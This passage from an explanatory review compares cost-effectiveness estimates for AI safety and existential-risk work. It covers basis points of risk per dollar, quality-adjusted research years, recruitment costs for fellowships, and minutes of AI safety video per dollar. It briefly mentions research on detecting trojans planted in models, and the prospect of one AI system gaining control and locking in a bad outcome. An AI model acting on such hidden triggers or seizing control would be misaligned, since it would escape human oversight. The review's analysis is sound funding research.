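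Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, traces some of the largest estimates to a confusion between risk per century and cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point over a long period. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. His scenario lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be below about 1.8 in a million. If the risk starts at 20% per century, it has to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000 in every century. People alive today may be far from able to achieve this, even though the resulting change in cumulative risk is tiny.

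The same point applies to the early biosecurity estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's survey model gave a cost of $0.125 to $5 per life-year. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes and assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost is $13 to $50, again slightly better than nets.

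### How many people there will be

Thorstad's other main complaint is that longtermists estimate how many people a place could hold and then assume it will be full. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries they have well below two. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing killed humanity off.

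With that many future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's AI programme costs $3,300 to $5,000 per life, about the same as bed nets. The usual replies are that groups with large families will become a growing share of the population, or that technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad points out that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline.

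Still, the projection assumes a constant birth rate for centuries, and no one can have much confidence in that assumption. The highest guesses dominate the average, as they do in forecasts of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 1% chance of a population 10,000 times larger multiplies the expected number of future people by about 100. Thorstad's projection also leaves out digital minds, which account for several of the largest estimates. He considers it an open question whether such minds are possible and whether creating them would be good.

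### Whether the danger will pass

The best reply to Thorstad's argument about continuing risk is that the risk may be unusually high now but may later fall and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period a "time of perils", when people have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to handle it.

Thorstad accepts that this could restore the high values, and calculates when it does. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

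| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never drops, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. A high value therefore requires a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology, which growth in wealth does not slow, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Every country also has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

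He sets aside the argument most relevant to AI safety, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by giving one system enough control to manage every other risk. If that is plausible, AI is the case where the danger could be both great and brief. A badly designed system with that much control could also make a bad outcome permanent, so getting the first one right would matter more.

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, focuses on how quickly the effects of present actions disappear. His model, as Thorstad describes it, compares two uses of $1 million. One is certain to produce 10,000 years of healthy life, about what a good health charity achieves. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Each year there is some probability that a later event, such as extinction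 from another cause, erases the difference the money made. The second use is better only if that probability is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, which lowers the threshold to 0.00145% a year, or about 0.15% per century.

These thresholds are strict partly because Tarsney expects money to reduce the risk so little. The first threshold implies that $1 million raises the chance of survival by about 2 in 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's guess for AI works out at 1 in 100 million for the same sum, which is half a million times as much, although their guess covers the coming century and Tarsney's covers the next thousand years. A modeller who accepted their figure could tolerate a much higher continuing risk.

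No one knows what the continuing risk will be, and a commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that Thorstad gives too little weight to that uncertainty, which Tarsney takes into account. The uncertainty makes a large difference to the expected value of preventing extinction. If there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century, the AI programme costs just under $100 per life, compared with $2,000 if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

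If the chance of the safer future is only one in 1,000, the cost per life goes back up to about $1,700. But if that future could last a million centuries, the same chance brings the cost down to $10. Greaves and MacAskill included their lower population estimates because they sympathised with the worry that tiny probabilities of speculative futures would otherwise determine the whole result. Uncertainty about how long safety would last brings the same problem back, even if humanity never leaves the Earth.

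## Estimates of AI safety work in risk reduced per dollar

A modeller can estimate how much existential risk a dollar removes and leave the value of the future to the reader. Modellers usually express this as the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point. A donor can compare two AI projects on this figure alone. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a project that costs about $3 billion per basis point is as cost-effective as the nets in Ituri. Published estimates for AI work range from a few million dollars per basis point to more than a trillion.

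### A hypothetical megaproject

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023. Users pick a project in global health, animal welfare or existential risk and enter a range for each input. The model then uses a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 runs to estimate the years of healthy life gained per $1,000.

For existential risk, the program also randomly sets in each run whether the project works, does nothing or backfires, and whether a catastrophe would have happened without it. In most runs, the project changes nothing. In a few, humanity survives because of it, and the program counts the years of human life that follow, by default until the year 3023. In a few others, the project causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. If a user extends the time horizon far enough for people to settle other stars, these rare runs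 determine the result. The average of 150,000 runs then swings between positive and negative, and stabilizes only after billions of runs.

One of the default projects is an "AI Misalignment Megaproject" costing $8 billion to $20 billion. In the default settings, it has a 97.3% chance of having no effect and a 70% chance of a good effect if it has any, so its overall chance of success is about 1.9%. A commenter calculated from these settings that the project lowers existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century, ignoring the chance that it backfires. If that means 0.6 percentage points (60 basis points), the project costs $133 million to $333 million per basis point. But with a 1.9% chance of success, success would have to lower the risk by about 32 points to produce that average reduction, so the baseline risk would have to be at least 32%. The program measures a project's effect as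 a proportional cut in yearly risk, so the 0.6% may instead be a share of the baseline risk. With a baseline of 10%, the project would then remove 6 basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each.

The commenter, who had put the chance of success at 3%, still thought $8 billion should buy more. The developers replied that they doubted money alone could solve the technical problem, and that getting companies and governments to adopt a solution looked extremely daunting. They had tried and failed to agree on authoritative defaults, and told readers to put "very little trust" in the ones they published.

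In a companion study, the organisation estimated how much risk a project has to remove to be more cost-effective than bed nets, counting only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. It modelled 12 hypothetical $100 million projects that differed in the chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect would be good, the size of any harm, and the risk removed if all went well. Projects that removed more than about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or one basis point per $667 million, were more than ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation.

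A project that reduces risk by 1.5 basis points (0.015 percentage points) per $1 billion produces about 200 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 19 for bed nets. The 200-year figure implies that about 1.3 trillion life-years are at stake, equivalent to a population of roughly 9 billion over 150 years. Counting only people alive today, with 40 years left each, would reduce the total to 320 billion life-years, and the same project would produce about 2.5 times as much healthy life per dollar as bed nets.

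The nine projects that the study did not dismiss as implausible remove between 0.2 and 7.2 basis points of risk per $1 billion. On the first reading of the 0.6%, the megaproject removes 3 to 7.5, which puts it near the top of that range and well above the tenfold threshold. On the second reading, with a 10% baseline, it removes 0.3 to 0.75, which is below the threshold. The study also found that a donor even slightly averse to wasting money or doing harm should reject any project that, if it has an effect, has a 45% chance of raising the risk. Rethink Priorities now uses a newer model to divide its own fund's money between causes.

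### Pricing the whole field

Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, prices AI safety by looking at everyone who works on it. SoGive commissioned the work, and Nuño Sempere wrote it some years before publishing it in July 2026. One researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe is too small to have an intuition about, he argues, whereas the effect of the whole field is large enough to grasp. The model needs four inputs, and SoGive added a note doubting every one of them:

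| Input | Sempere's range | What SoGive suspected | Effect of that change on the cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk the field has removed | 0.01%–2% | Could be higher | Lower |
| People in the field | 300–10,000 | Could be fewer | Lower |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000–$150,000 | Could be higher | Higher |
| Average career so far | 3–7 years | Could be much shorter | Lower |

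Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 1,700 people working for 4.6 years at $102,000 a year each, or roughly $800 million in total. The middle of the range for risk reduction is 14 basis points, so each basis point has cost about $57 million. Sempere's simulation gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million. The median is lower than $57 million, probably because his distribution for the risk reduction is weighted towards the upper end of its range.

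The first input, the share of existential risk that the field has removed, matters most. Its range covers a factor of 200, compared with 33 for the number of people and just over 2 for each of the others, and it is the only input for which nobody has any data. Sempere reached the upper limit by elimination. He felt sure that the share was below 50%, then below 20%, 10% and 5%, and settled on 2%.

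The choice of average matters even more here than in surveys of the baseline risk. The mean of the simulated costs is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median, because in a few runs the field has achieved almost nothing. For a donor with a fixed budget, the relevant figure is $7.4 million per basis point, which comes from averaging the risk removed per dollar across runs and then converting that average to a cost.

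All these figures leave out any harm the field has done. Sempere is not sure that it has done more good than harm, since people from the closely related "rationality" community helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If it has done more harm, its spending has not reduced risk overall. The model also estimates the average cost of each basis point so far, not the cost of the next one. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, which similarly divides a field's effect by its headcount, objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would.

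### AI safety against food without sunlight

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with research into foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, that people could produce if a nuclear war or giant volcanic eruption blocked the sun. The four researchers study these foods themselves, and two have also published on AI safety.

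The AI half of their model adds one researcher to the field for a whole career. With the average value of each input, it runs as follows:

1. AI is expected to cost humanity about 5.4% of its long-term potential. This combines two estimates: a 16% total existential risk of which AI accounts for 26%, with two-thirds of the weight, and a direct guess of 8%, with one-third.
2. Doubling a field of 500 researchers would avert 3% of that loss, or 0.006% per added researcher.
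3. Returns diminish, so the first researcher added achieves 1.4 times the average.
4. Each newcomer draws others in, so the field eventually gains 2.3 people.
5. A career costs $6 million.

Multiplying these inputs gives a risk reduction of about a tenth of a basis point per newcomer, at $57 million per basis point. This figure matches the middle of Sempere's ranges by coincidence. The full simulation gives between 2 × 10^−14 and 10^−11 of humanity's potential per dollar, or $10 million to $5 billion per basis point. Denkenberger and colleagues leave out the pay of the extra 1.3 people, which they concede favors AI safety. Including it would raise the cost from $57 million to about $131 million per basis point.

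Resilient foods came out far ahead of AI safety. In the version of the model based partly on a survey, the first $100 million spent on resilient foods reduces risk at an average cost of between $50,000 and $50 million per basis point. Denkenberger and colleagues were about 84% confident that even the last dollar of that $100 million would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety.

The published reviews of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* are sceptical of this half. One reviewer thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war, and the researchers agreed that their cost was probably too low. Their reply also wrongly converts their median of 2 × 10^−10 per dollar into 500 basis points per $1 billion. The correct figure is 2,000, or $500,000 per basis point. At that price, $100 million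 would remove two percentage points of existential risk.

Other evaluators have been much less generous. In his 2021 evaluations of longtermist organisations, Sempere strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates, including its allowance for cost overruns. ALLFED is the charity that coordinates work on resilient foods. A researcher at Rethink Priorities later made an extremely rough estimate of $260 million per basis point for a related project to scale up food production quickly in a nuclear winter, about 500 times the corrected figure.

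### Two guesses from LessWrong

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, took a couple of hours to produce. Its low estimate assumes that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1%. Its median estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%. A year of one person's research saves about 40 years of life in the low estimate and a million in the median. A high estimate was also planned, assuming that everybody lives until the heat death of the universe, but its numbers were too large for the calculator.

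The calculation has no baseline risk, so the 1% and 5% are effectively percentage points. The low estimate is 200,000 years of research per basis point, and the median is 50 years. The post doesn't include the cost of a researcher. At $100,000 a year, about the middle of Sempere's range, the low estimate comes to $20 billion per basis point and the median to $5 million. If the percentages were shares of a 10% risk, both costs would be ten times higher.

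### Where the spread comes from

The table adds the estimates from earlier sections that can be converted to the same unit. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Estimate | What it models | Key inputs | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry and Melchin (2017) | Research on existential risk in general | 10,000 researchers halve a 7% risk in ten years, at $50,000 a year each | $14 million |
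| Lewis (2018) | A century-long project against extinction risk | $1 billion a year removes 1% of a 1% risk | $100 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill (2021) | Well-targeted AI safety spending | $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk | $10 billion |
| Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) | One more AI safety career | Doubling a field of 500 averts 0.1%–10% of the loss; $3–10 million per career | $10 million–$5 billion |
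| Rethink Priorities (2023) | Hypothetical AI megaproject | 0.6% reduction, by a commenter's calculation, for $8–20 billion | $133–333 million if the 0.6% is absolute; $1.3–3.3 billion if it is a share of a 10% risk |
| Jones (2025) | National spending on AI risk | A year of American GDP removes a quarter of a 1% risk | $1.1 trillion |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) | The AI safety field | 1% chance of a 1-point cut, or 50% chance of a 5-point cut | $20 billion (low) or $5 million (median), at $100,000 per researcher-year |
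| Sempere (2026, written earlier) | The AI safety field so far | 300–10,000 people have removed 0.01%–2% | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion, median $26.7 million |

Five of these models separate the baseline risk from the share of it that money removes, so their estimates can be recalculated using the same baseline, here 5%. The figures for Denkenberger and colleagues use their average inputs.

| Estimate | Baseline risk | Share removed per $1 billion | Cost per basis point | Cost with a 5% baseline |
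|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry and Melchin | 7% | 10% | $14 million | $20 million |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 5.4% | 3.2% | $57 million | $62 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1% | 1% | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Lewis | 1% | 0.01% | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Jones | 1% | 0.0009% | $1.1 trillion | $220 billion |

If every estimate assumed the same baseline risk of catastrophe, the gap between the highest and lowest cost would narrow from about 78,000-fold to about 11,000-fold. Greaves and MacAskill's figure would change the most, because they deliberately chose a low risk. The remaining gap comes from different assumptions about what share of the risk a given amount of spending would remove, so agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is would leave most of the disagreement in place.

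Some of that disagreement is about scale. Jones averages over $28 trillion of spending, while Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the effect of the next dollar in a field that has already spent $3 billion. If returns fall in proportion to the money already spent, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the average dollar of the $28 trillion should achieve about a thousandth as much as that next dollar. Jones's and Denkenberger and colleagues' estimates of the share of risk removed per dollar differ by a factor of about 3,600, so after adjusting for scale they are within a factor of four. Scale explains much less of the gap between Denkenberger and colleagues and Lewis, a factor of about 9 out of 320, and the rest is a difference of opinion about what money can do.

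A basis point of cumulative risk is much harder to remove than a basis point of risk this century. SoGive's *Thresholds 1* considers a case where humanity could last another 800,000 years and faces a one-in-six risk each century. Raising the chance of lasting that long to one basis point would require cutting each century's risk by 1,656 basis points, to about 0.11%. SoGive also collected other people's estimates of what a basis point is worth to a funder, and found it unclear which kind most of those people meant.

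The models in the table all seem to estimate risk over the coming decades or century, so this confusion probably explains little of their spread. Their definitions of catastrophe also differ fairly little. Jones models extinction, while Denkenberger and colleagues model any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and the two risks might differ by a factor of four or so. Labour costs can matter more. The commenter on Barry and Melchin's model thought a year of research could cost ten times the $50,000 they allowed, which would raise their result to $140 million.

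### Whether agreement is evidence

Four of the central estimates are fairly close, within a factor of 12 of each other: $5 million for the LessWrong median, $14 million for Barry and Melchin, $26.7 million for Sempere and $57 million for Denkenberger and colleagues. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be among separate measurements, because all four start with a guess at what a whole field of researchers can achieve and divide it by the field's cost. That cost is known to within a factor of ten or so, so the agreement mostly means that the guesses were similar.

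The people making these guesses also reuse one another's work. Denkenberger and colleagues built the AI half of their model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of MIRI and from work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, which they considered the only credible public source. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduces an interactive tool that uses one of Cotton-Barratt's methods to answer the same question, and it is probably one of the sources behind the Denkenberger model. Michael Dickens, who in 2016 published a spreadsheet for comparing causes, helped write Rethink Priorities' program. Lewis took the 1% reduction in risk from Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

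Surveys have this problem too. Denkenberger and colleagues sent theirs to 32 researchers and got about eight replies, two of them from members of their own team. Sandberg alone provided the inputs for the other version of their model. He had not seen the survey version's inputs. But the team accepted, in their reply to the reviewers of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, that a few early works, such as a 2008 Oxford survey of catastrophic risks, might have anchored everyone in such a small field.

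Rethink Priorities' companion study cannot confirm the earlier estimates either, because Rethink Priorities judged the plausibility of the study's 12 projects partly by whether their effects fell within the range other researchers had already proposed. A project in line with the old estimates was therefore bound to look reasonable.

In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), the forum contributor Linch suggested that funders should pay between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point of risk reduced. Linch worked backwards from one project that people had recently come round to funding. Thomas Kwa then used Linch's figure to price a wide range of other projects. In 2022 Linch added a note calling the numbers off-the-cuff and worrying about "information cascades", in which people mistake repetition of a single guess for independent support.

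Copying figures spreads mistakes as well as guesses. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* offers a calculator for people considering a career in the field. Its most disputed input is the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, which superforecasters put at 0.38% and experts at 3%. A reader noticed that another of its risk figures, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, was wrong. The author had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number. A commenter pointed out that the correction made AI safety work look better.

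Sempere's own review of past estimates contains a larger error. It converts the megaproject's 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion into $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which is about 83 times too low even on the more favourable reading. This makes Rethink Priorities appear to agree closely with the LessWrong median of $5 million, although Rethink Priorities' developers were among those more doubtful about what money could achieve.

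## Estimates that stop at research years or viewing minutes

Some modellers stop at an intermediate unit that stands in for the final goal, such as a year of research or a minute of video watched, so that they don't have to guess how much risk a piece of work removes. People can count researchers and minutes, notice when a count is wrong, and compare two training courses without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

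A health charity that counts the bed nets it hands out can use trials to estimate the deaths averted, but no trial connects research years to existential risk. The blogger Scott Alexander faced this problem when he reviewed about $3 million of grants he had organised. In a passage quoted in *Mo Putera's Quick takes*, he wrote that persuading a government to regulate AI is good but cannot count as an end result unless the rules prevent a disaster.

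Estimates that stop at research years or viewing minutes leave different kinds of work in different units. A donor choosing between a workshop and a video then has to guess how many viewing minutes are worth one research year.

### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published models of programmes that train AI safety researchers or draw existing researchers into the field. Its modellers accepted that basis points would make comparisons easier, but thought that using them would require strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes.

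They used the quality-adjusted research year (QARY) instead. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model converts other people's work into this unit by multiplying their hours by several weights:

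- Role: a scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
- Ability: the average machine learning researcher counts as 1.
- Relevance: adversarial robustness counts as 1, detecting "trojans" (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) as 10, and a topic with little bearing on safety as 0.
- Career: the weight depends on productivity at each age, the chance that the person is still in AI, and a discount of 20% for each year of delay.

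The model adds up the result over 60 years with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit. In CAIS's simplest example, a $100,000 programme persuades 100 scientists to spend 1% of their time on adversarial robustness for 60 years. Without discounting, that is 0.6 QARYs each and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
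| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Hiring a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
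| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The scientist and the PhD student are hypothetical comparisons. CAIS assumed that both were ten times as able as average and would work on trojans, so a year of the scientist's time starts at 100 QARYs and falls to 84 after discounting and a small adjustment for productivity. The Atlas estimate is unusually uncertain because the modellers had not discussed its inputs with the main organisers and the fellowship had aims beyond technical research.

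The estimates depend heavily on how relevant CAIS considers each research topic. CAIS also modelled a hypothetical prize with a slightly smaller budget, on a topic it considered ten times as relevant as trojans, and estimated that it would be 25 times as cost-effective as the real prize. CAIS says that two plausible views about relevance could lead to results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

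The discount rate matters most when comparing students with professionals. CAIS chose 20% because early researchers can shape a young field that is growing quickly. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when an undergraduate might finish a PhD. Someone who expects research to become 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have better AI systems to study, would give up a year of research today for less than three months of research then. The undergraduate stipends and the trojan prize have similar scores in the table, so the choice of discount rate could easily reverse their order.

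### How a $5,200 social event came first

The social event cost about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop, $300 for the prize and $500,000 for the scientist. These differences almost determine the ranking. CAIS first gave every participant in the three conference programmes the same small effect, before applying any weights for role, relevance or time. At that stage, the social event was 11 times as cost-effective as the workshop. With all the weights included, it was 9 times as cost-effective. The event was cheap partly because the conference had already brought the researchers together.

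The evidence for the benefit is much weaker. CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee, and even that count was a very rough estimate. It estimated how far the event changed people's research by asking practitioners what they believed. CAIS admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important input, and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

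A reader who examined the code was surprised by how much the model assigned to each attendee of the social event, about half a QARY. Under the model's weights, that is quite a small amount, equal to a professor moving ten hours of work from an irrelevant topic to trojans. The event would match the hired scientist's cost-effectiveness even if the average attendee's change equaled only three and a half minutes of a professor's time.

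This makes the event look low-risk but the estimate almost impossible to check, since no survey of 300 people could detect a change of ten hours in a career. A funder also couldn't buy 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on social events. One event adds 150, less than half as many as the workshop, and CAIS warned that socials are much harder to scale up. It concluded that a funder with a sizeable budget should probably run several kinds of programme.

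### The cost of a new researcher

Another approach is to count how many people a programme brings into the field. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. It commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, whose directors were former participants. Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after their camp. Excluding those with previous research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

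Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5% to 10% of camp participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so they put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. This estimate applies a conversion rate from earlier, much smaller camps to the budgets for future ones.

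A survey of 249 past participants led to a less favourable estimate. Only 24 responded, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal. If none of the other 245 changed course, the conversion rate is 1.6% and a new researcher costs $37,000 to $187,000.

These figures cover recruitment only. Holton and Yagudin estimate that funding a researcher costs about $80,000 a year, so the total depends mainly on who pays the salary. If each recruit removes a tenth of a basis point of existential risk, as in Denkenberger and colleagues' model, then $30,000 per recruit is $300,000 per basis point. Their own figure was nearly 200 times higher because they included the cost of a whole career.

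In the discussion of the assessment, one of its authors tried converting the result into QARYs. Ten years of research for $30,000 came to 333 QARYs per $1 million. Applying CAIS's discount and counting only the half of the recruits who might become scientists reduced this to about 75. A three-year delay before they started would halve that, and the camp would then rank between the summer course and the student group.

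More recent figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. While raising money for its 2026 programmes, it put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety. Costs may have risen since. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing, which would come to $39,000 over three months, before housing, meals and travel.

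Dividing $40,800 by 80% gives $51,000 per alumnus in the field, but some would have entered it anyway. Among the AI Safety Camp participants who answered the survey, 71% worked on AI safety at least as a side project, nine times the share whose careers Holton and Yagudin thought the camp had changed. If the same ratio held for MATS, each additional researcher would cost about $460,000. The ratio may be quite different for MATS, which is more intensive than the camp, and the 2025 MATS alumni survey is not enough to determine it. MATS warns that the 123 people who chose to respond were disproportionately successful alumni, and that their accounts of how the fellowship helped them are subjective.

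In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme it was funding among their top four influences, and a quarter named a university group. But the survey left out people who went through the same programmes and then did something else, so it cannot show how often the programmes work.

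### Minutes of video per dollar

Views are easier to count than career changes. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through the funding platform Manifund, and Austin Chen of Manifund published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They ranked channels by this formula:

quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

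Abramovitch used creators' own viewing data where they supplied them, and otherwise assumed that people watched a third of each video. Costs included unpaid work at the creator's market rate, minus any income from advertising and sponsorship. The last three terms in the brackets are quality scores:

- Audience is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and higher for people with more influence or talent.
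- Fidelity measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, relative to the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person scoring it wants viewers to hear.

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, Abramovitch estimated that, before any quality adjustment, a dollar would buy about 10 minutes if a donor paid people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 minutes through YouTube promotion or a Super Bowl advert. The best results came from channels that earned money, such as AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

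Abramovitch put the Cognitive Revolution podcast's costs at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so subtracting revenue from costs triples its score. He acknowledged that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formula. A channel that covered all its costs would have an infinite score, even though it would not need a donation.

The quality scores can reverse the order of two channels. Abramovitch gave Miles a total score of about 12 and gave Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok clips 0.1. Trazzi thought his clips deserved about 1. The table uses Abramovitch's original data for Miles and Trazzi's corrected viewing figures for the clips.

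| Channel and scorer | Minutes per dollar | Quality score | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, scored by Abramovitch | 32 | 12 | 380 |
| Trazzi's clips, scored by Abramovitch | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's clips, scored by Trazzi | 160 | 1 | 160 |

The clips get five times as many viewing minutes per dollar as Miles's videos, but after Abramovitch's adjustment, Miles is ahead by a factor of 24. Miles's high audience score came partly from an informal poll of about 50 people, most of them at gatherings in San Francisco, who all named him first when asked about AI safety YouTubers. Abramovitch conceded that the sample was biased towards people in that city and in AI safety, but said he particularly wanted to reach these viewers.

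The measurable inputs contained large errors too. The original figure for Trazzi's clips was 18 minutes per dollar. Miles wrote that the study made him look 12 to 15 times less cost-effective than he was, because it overstated his funding and left out his popular videos for another channel. Chen replied that the cost was meant to include years of unpaid work. Creators found these mistakes soon after publication.

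### Whether minutes are worth counting

Trazzi's main objection was that viewing minutes don't measure whether viewers act. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi pointed to a video by the channel Siliconversations that asked viewers to email their political representatives and produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A video by Rational Animations with about 18 times as many views seems to have produced far fewer emails. Trazzi proposed replacing minutes with views multiplied by the number of successful requests for action per view, but admitted that this could be short-sighted, since a video might start a career change that takes years.

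Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted career changes, protests and letters to governments. He defended viewing minutes as a proxy, arguing that people rarely act after watching a one-minute clip. Michael Dickens argued in the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the study, that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Trazzi's TikTok clips ranked first by views per dollar, with about six times as many as the runner-up.

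Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes declined only slightly. When asked how many people watching for an hour would be as valuable as 100 million watching for two minutes, he said between 4 million and 6 million. This implies that a minute of the short video is worth 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as a minute of the long one.

Trazzi also complained that some podcasts had bought views through advertising, and that those viewers rarely engaged with what they saw. Abramovitch replied that the formula already counts advertising as a cost, and that adverts work poorly for videos people do not want to watch. But unless somebody lowers the audience score, the formula gives a minute bought through advertising the same value as one a viewer chose to watch. Chen accepted that paid viewers are usually less engaged and that the remaining question was how much to adjust for this.

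Abramovitch answered the complaint that the scores are opinions by saying he had published the spreadsheet so that people could enter their own. That makes disagreements visible but does not resolve them. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns through the press, suggested surveying audiences instead, and reported that 22% of people exposed to its media work had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. A later proposal on Manifund asked for $14,800 to hold eight watch parties and test the viewing measure against what people understood. Meanwhile, Mox, the San Francisco venue, had advertised its planned fellowship for video creators with a figure of about 120 viewing minutes per dollar.

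80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity, has excellent viewing data but still cannot say what a minute of viewing is worth. Its first long video about AI cost about $160,000 and was watched for 1.4 million hours, or roughly 11 cents an hour. The second cost about $174,000 and was watched for 419,000 hours, or roughly 40 cents an hour. 80,000 Hours (2025) guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. By that guess, the first video cost between 34 cents and $34 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. In December 2025 the charity had not yet settled on a final measure of the videos' impact.

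An exchange rate between videos and research would be even harder to justify. At 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, a good channel is as cost-effective as CAIS's workshop if 1,000 hours of viewing lead to one additional QARY. The break-even point is about 115 hours for the social event and 8,500 for the prize. Chen was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of a quality-adjusted minute, and wondered whether he should have asked grantmakers what they would pay for one. CAIS suggested that funders could at least set a rate between QARYs and other goods and apply it consistently. Without such a rate, its models give no value to the work of politicians and lobbyists.

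## How policy and advocacy work is modelled

Modellers who do put a value on lobbying and campaigning usually multiply a chain of estimates:

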